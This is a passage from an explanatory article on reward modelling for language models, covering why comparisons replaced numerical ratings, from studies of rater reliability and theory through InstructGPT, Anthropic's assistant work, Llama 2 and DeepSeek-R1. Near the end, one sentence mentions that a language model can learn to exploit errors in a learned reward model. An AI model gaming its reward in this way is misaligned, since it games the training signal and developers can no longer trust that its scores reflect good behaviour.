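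Wang and colleagues did not train language models on the score-regression and Bradley–Terry rewards separately, so they can't say which reward produces the better language model. They did run a related test with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model trained on real comparisons scored 52.8 on Arena Hard, and the one trained on comparisons inferred from the ratings scored 47.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of simpler instructions, they scored 40.4 and 32.6. Both models were trained with a comparison loss, so this result favours collecting comparisons if one plans to train on them, but it doesn't test score regression.

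## Why did later systems ask people for comparisons?

Even in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons less because of the ablation than because they had found it "much easier" for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robots and on new behaviours such as the backflip. They report this as their experience and give no measurement.

Their experience is plausible, because comparing clips doesn't require a scale. Someone who scores clips from 1 to 10 has to decide what a 6 looks like and stick to it for hours, while the agent keeps improving. A clip that earned an 8 on the first day might deserve a 3 by the end. If several contractors label the same run, they also have to agree on the scale.

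### Are people more consistent when they compare?

Researchers who evaluate computer-generated text and animation have measured how well people agree by asking several of them to judge the same items. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged how human-like computer-generated gestures looked, either by rating them or by choosing between two. Reliability between judges, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for choices, a statistically significant difference.

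*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compares two ways of labelling how positive or negative words and phrases are. Some people rated each term, while others looked at several terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. The researchers split each set of labels into random halves, scored every term from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst choices reached 0.95 with only 30% as many labels, and their advantage was largest when labels were scarce.

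The results for summaries are mixed. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), people judged summaries by ranking them or by rating them on a scale up to 7. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between individual judgements of coherence was 0.43 for rankings and 0.22 for ratings. For repetition, agreement was higher for ratings, at 0.27 against 0.18. Most summaries contained no repetition and got the top rating, so the people ranking them probably had to separate summaries that were equally good. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers averaged the judgements, and the averages from two halves of the data had a correlation of at least 0.91 for every method.

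Some kinds of numerical score are more reliable than choices. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019) reports that magnitude estimation, in which people score an item relative to a reference item, was more reliable than both ordinary ratings and best–worst choices. *RankME* (2018) also reports more reliable judgements from a method that combines a continuous scale with relative assessment. Part of the benefit of comparisons may therefore come from seeing another item, which people can also do when giving scores.

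### What distorted ratings do to learning

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, worked out mathematically how errors in people's labels affect learning. In their setting, an agent learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. It sees a situation, takes one action and gets one reward, much as a chatbot answers a single prompt.

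Ji and colleagues model a person's ratings as a distorted version of the true reward. A higher reward always gets a higher rating on average, so the average ratings are in the right order, but their sizes may be wrong. In their main example, the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and the average rating is its square. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03 and makes it easier for random errors to hide. They describe this as the behaviour of opinionated raters, who push low ratings lower and high ratings higher. But the example only covers raters who are too harsh, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it.

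This distortion slows learning. The error in an average of n ratings shrinks as 1/√n. For rewards near zero, undoing the square requires another square root, so the error in the estimated reward shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). In the worst case, 100 times as many ratings reduce the agent's shortfall from the best policy by a factor of about 3.2. If people's comparisons instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the true reward, the guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so 100 times as many comparisons reduce it by a factor of about 10.

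Ratings can do even worse when the data contain few examples of some actions. Ji and colleagues show that, for any sufficiently large number of ratings, there is a problem where a standard cautious algorithm falls well short of the best policy. The algorithm penalises actions that are rare in the data, but an unusually high rating can outweigh the penalty. Knowing the exact form of the rating errors would fix this, but anyone is unlikely to know it in practice.

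So far, only the ratings have been treated as distorted. Ji and colleagues also analyse the case where people compare items by their distorted rewards. In that case, with two actions to choose between, ratings need fewer labels than comparisons as long as the variance of the rating noise is at most 4. This limit is generous because it allows a standard deviation of 2 on a scale where average ratings run from 0 to 1.

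However, this result also assumes very unreliable comparisons. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a person only a 73% chance of picking the best possible action over the worst. People would presumably do better when the difference is obvious.

Ji and colleagues conclude that comparisons succeed in practice because people's comparisons are less biased and noisy than their scores. They infer this from the success of systems trained on comparisons and do not measure any human labels. Their theory also can't explain the 2017 result on robots, because the oracle's scores had neither bias nor noise.

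Even badly distorted ratings can contain more useful information than their order alone. In *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings*, Wang and Shah prove that some methods that use the scores beat every method that uses only the ranking, even if an adversary chooses the distortions, although the gain can be very small. This contradicts the common belief that only the order is useful when nobody knows how people distort their scores.

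### From Atari to chatbots

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue text in a particular style and to summarise articles. Labellers chose the best of four candidate texts. Reading the prompt takes time, and showing four options spreads that time over more text.

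The loss extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to four. The probability that a labeller picks an option is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. If the reward model gives the options scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probability that the labeller picks the first is 7.389 / 12.107, or 0.610.

Ziegler and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the method and explain in a footnote why they used comparisons. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent, fine-grained distinctions when asked for a number, and experiments on synthetic tasks confirmed that comparisons were "almost as useful". The footnote does not cite the ablation or identify the experiments. If it refers to the ablation, "almost as useful" is an odd description of the robotics result, in which comparisons did much better. Taken literally, the phrase means that numbers were slightly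 more useful when a program supplied the labels. The researchers would then have given up that advantage because people struggled to give consistent numbers.

Choosing the best of four consistently was also hard. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the questions about summaries of Reddit posts.

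In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to pairs of summaries and worked much more closely with their labellers. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. To support their choice of comparisons over ratings, they cite ACUTE-Eval, a method for evaluating chatbots by comparing conversations. They mention the 2017 paper only as related work on agents in simulated environments and trace their reward model to research on ranking search results.

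They did use ratings to evaluate the finished models. On news articles, their model's summaries were about half as long as those from models trained on news, which made the two hard to compare, so labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7 on four qualities. Comparisons are easiest when the items differ mainly in quality, and separate ratings can be more informative when the items differ greatly in length.

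*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, in order "to speed up comparison collection". A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36.

These comparisons are not independent, because each of nine answers appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which also meant the reward model scored each answer only once.

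Ouyang and colleagues cite Christiano's paper for the general method, but their main text doesn't argue for comparisons over scores. They note that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way" to give feedback, and suggest that labellers could edit or criticise answers instead. Their labellers agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one person each, so they could not average out disagreements as studies of human evaluation do.

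*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected comparisons during conversations. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two replies and chose the more helpful one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The paper's discussion of related work covers InstructGPT and LaMDA, a Google chatbot trained on absolute ratings, but not the 2017 paper. Bai and colleagues note that their method differs from LaMDA's but do not criticise ratings.

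Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Even so, Bai and colleagues show an advantage of the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives differences between scores a clear meaning. If one reply scores 1 point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, whereas a 1-point difference on a rating scale has no such built-in meaning. For reward models trained only on helpfulness, the formula's predictions were very accurate on new comparisons.

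The reward model still doesn't learn whether either reply is any good. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes a partial solution. Its preference models follow the design of Ziegler and colleagues, but raters can also mark every option as bad. When a rater does this, the loss treats it as a choice of an imaginary extra option with a fixed score of 0, which pushes the scores of the real options down.

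Christiano is an author of the Ziegler, Stiennon and InstructGPT papers, and Dario Amodei, who also worked on the 2017 paper, contributed to the Ziegler, Stiennon and Anthropic papers. Both knew about the ablation, but none of the four teams cites its result when explaining how they collected their labels. The reasons they give concern people's consistency and time. The 2017 paper's influence on the method is well documented, but it is only a guess that the ablation played a part.

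### The return of scores

A plain comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's crowdworkers could indicate how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) made more use of it. Annotators chose between two answers and marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The loss then required a wider gap between the scores when the preference was stronger:

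loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−(S1 − S2 − m)))]

Here S1 is the score of the chosen answer, S2 is the score of the other answer, and m is the margin, which is larger for stronger preferences. If S1 is 1 point higher than S2, the loss is 0.313 with no margin and 0.693 with a margin of 1, so with the margin, training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta found that the margin helped most on pairs with a clear difference in quality, but dropped it for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit had diminished as the data grew. The scaled loss in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 (2025) instead gives strong preferences more weight, as HelpSteer2-Preference had done.

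Other reward models produce ratings directly. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reward model (2024) uses regression to predict ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a language model to critique each answer before scoring it from 1 to 10. Because the model can evaluate several answers together, its scores can be partly relative, rather like magnitude estimation.

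Bradley–Terry reward models remain a standard baseline in research. It is harder to tell how common they are in commercial systems, because the leading companies publish few details of their training.

For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a learned reward. A program checks whether the final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests, and the result becomes the reward. DeepSeek used this approach for the reasoning tasks in DeepSeek-R1 (2025), partly because a language model can learn to exploit the errors of a learned reward model. Like the 2017 oracle, the program gives a numerical score without human inconsistency, but the language model trains on that score directly, so no reward model has to fit it.

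DeepSeek still needed learned rewards for general requests, where a program can't check the answer. It trained a helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by another language model, and a safety reward model on single answers labelled safe or unsafe.
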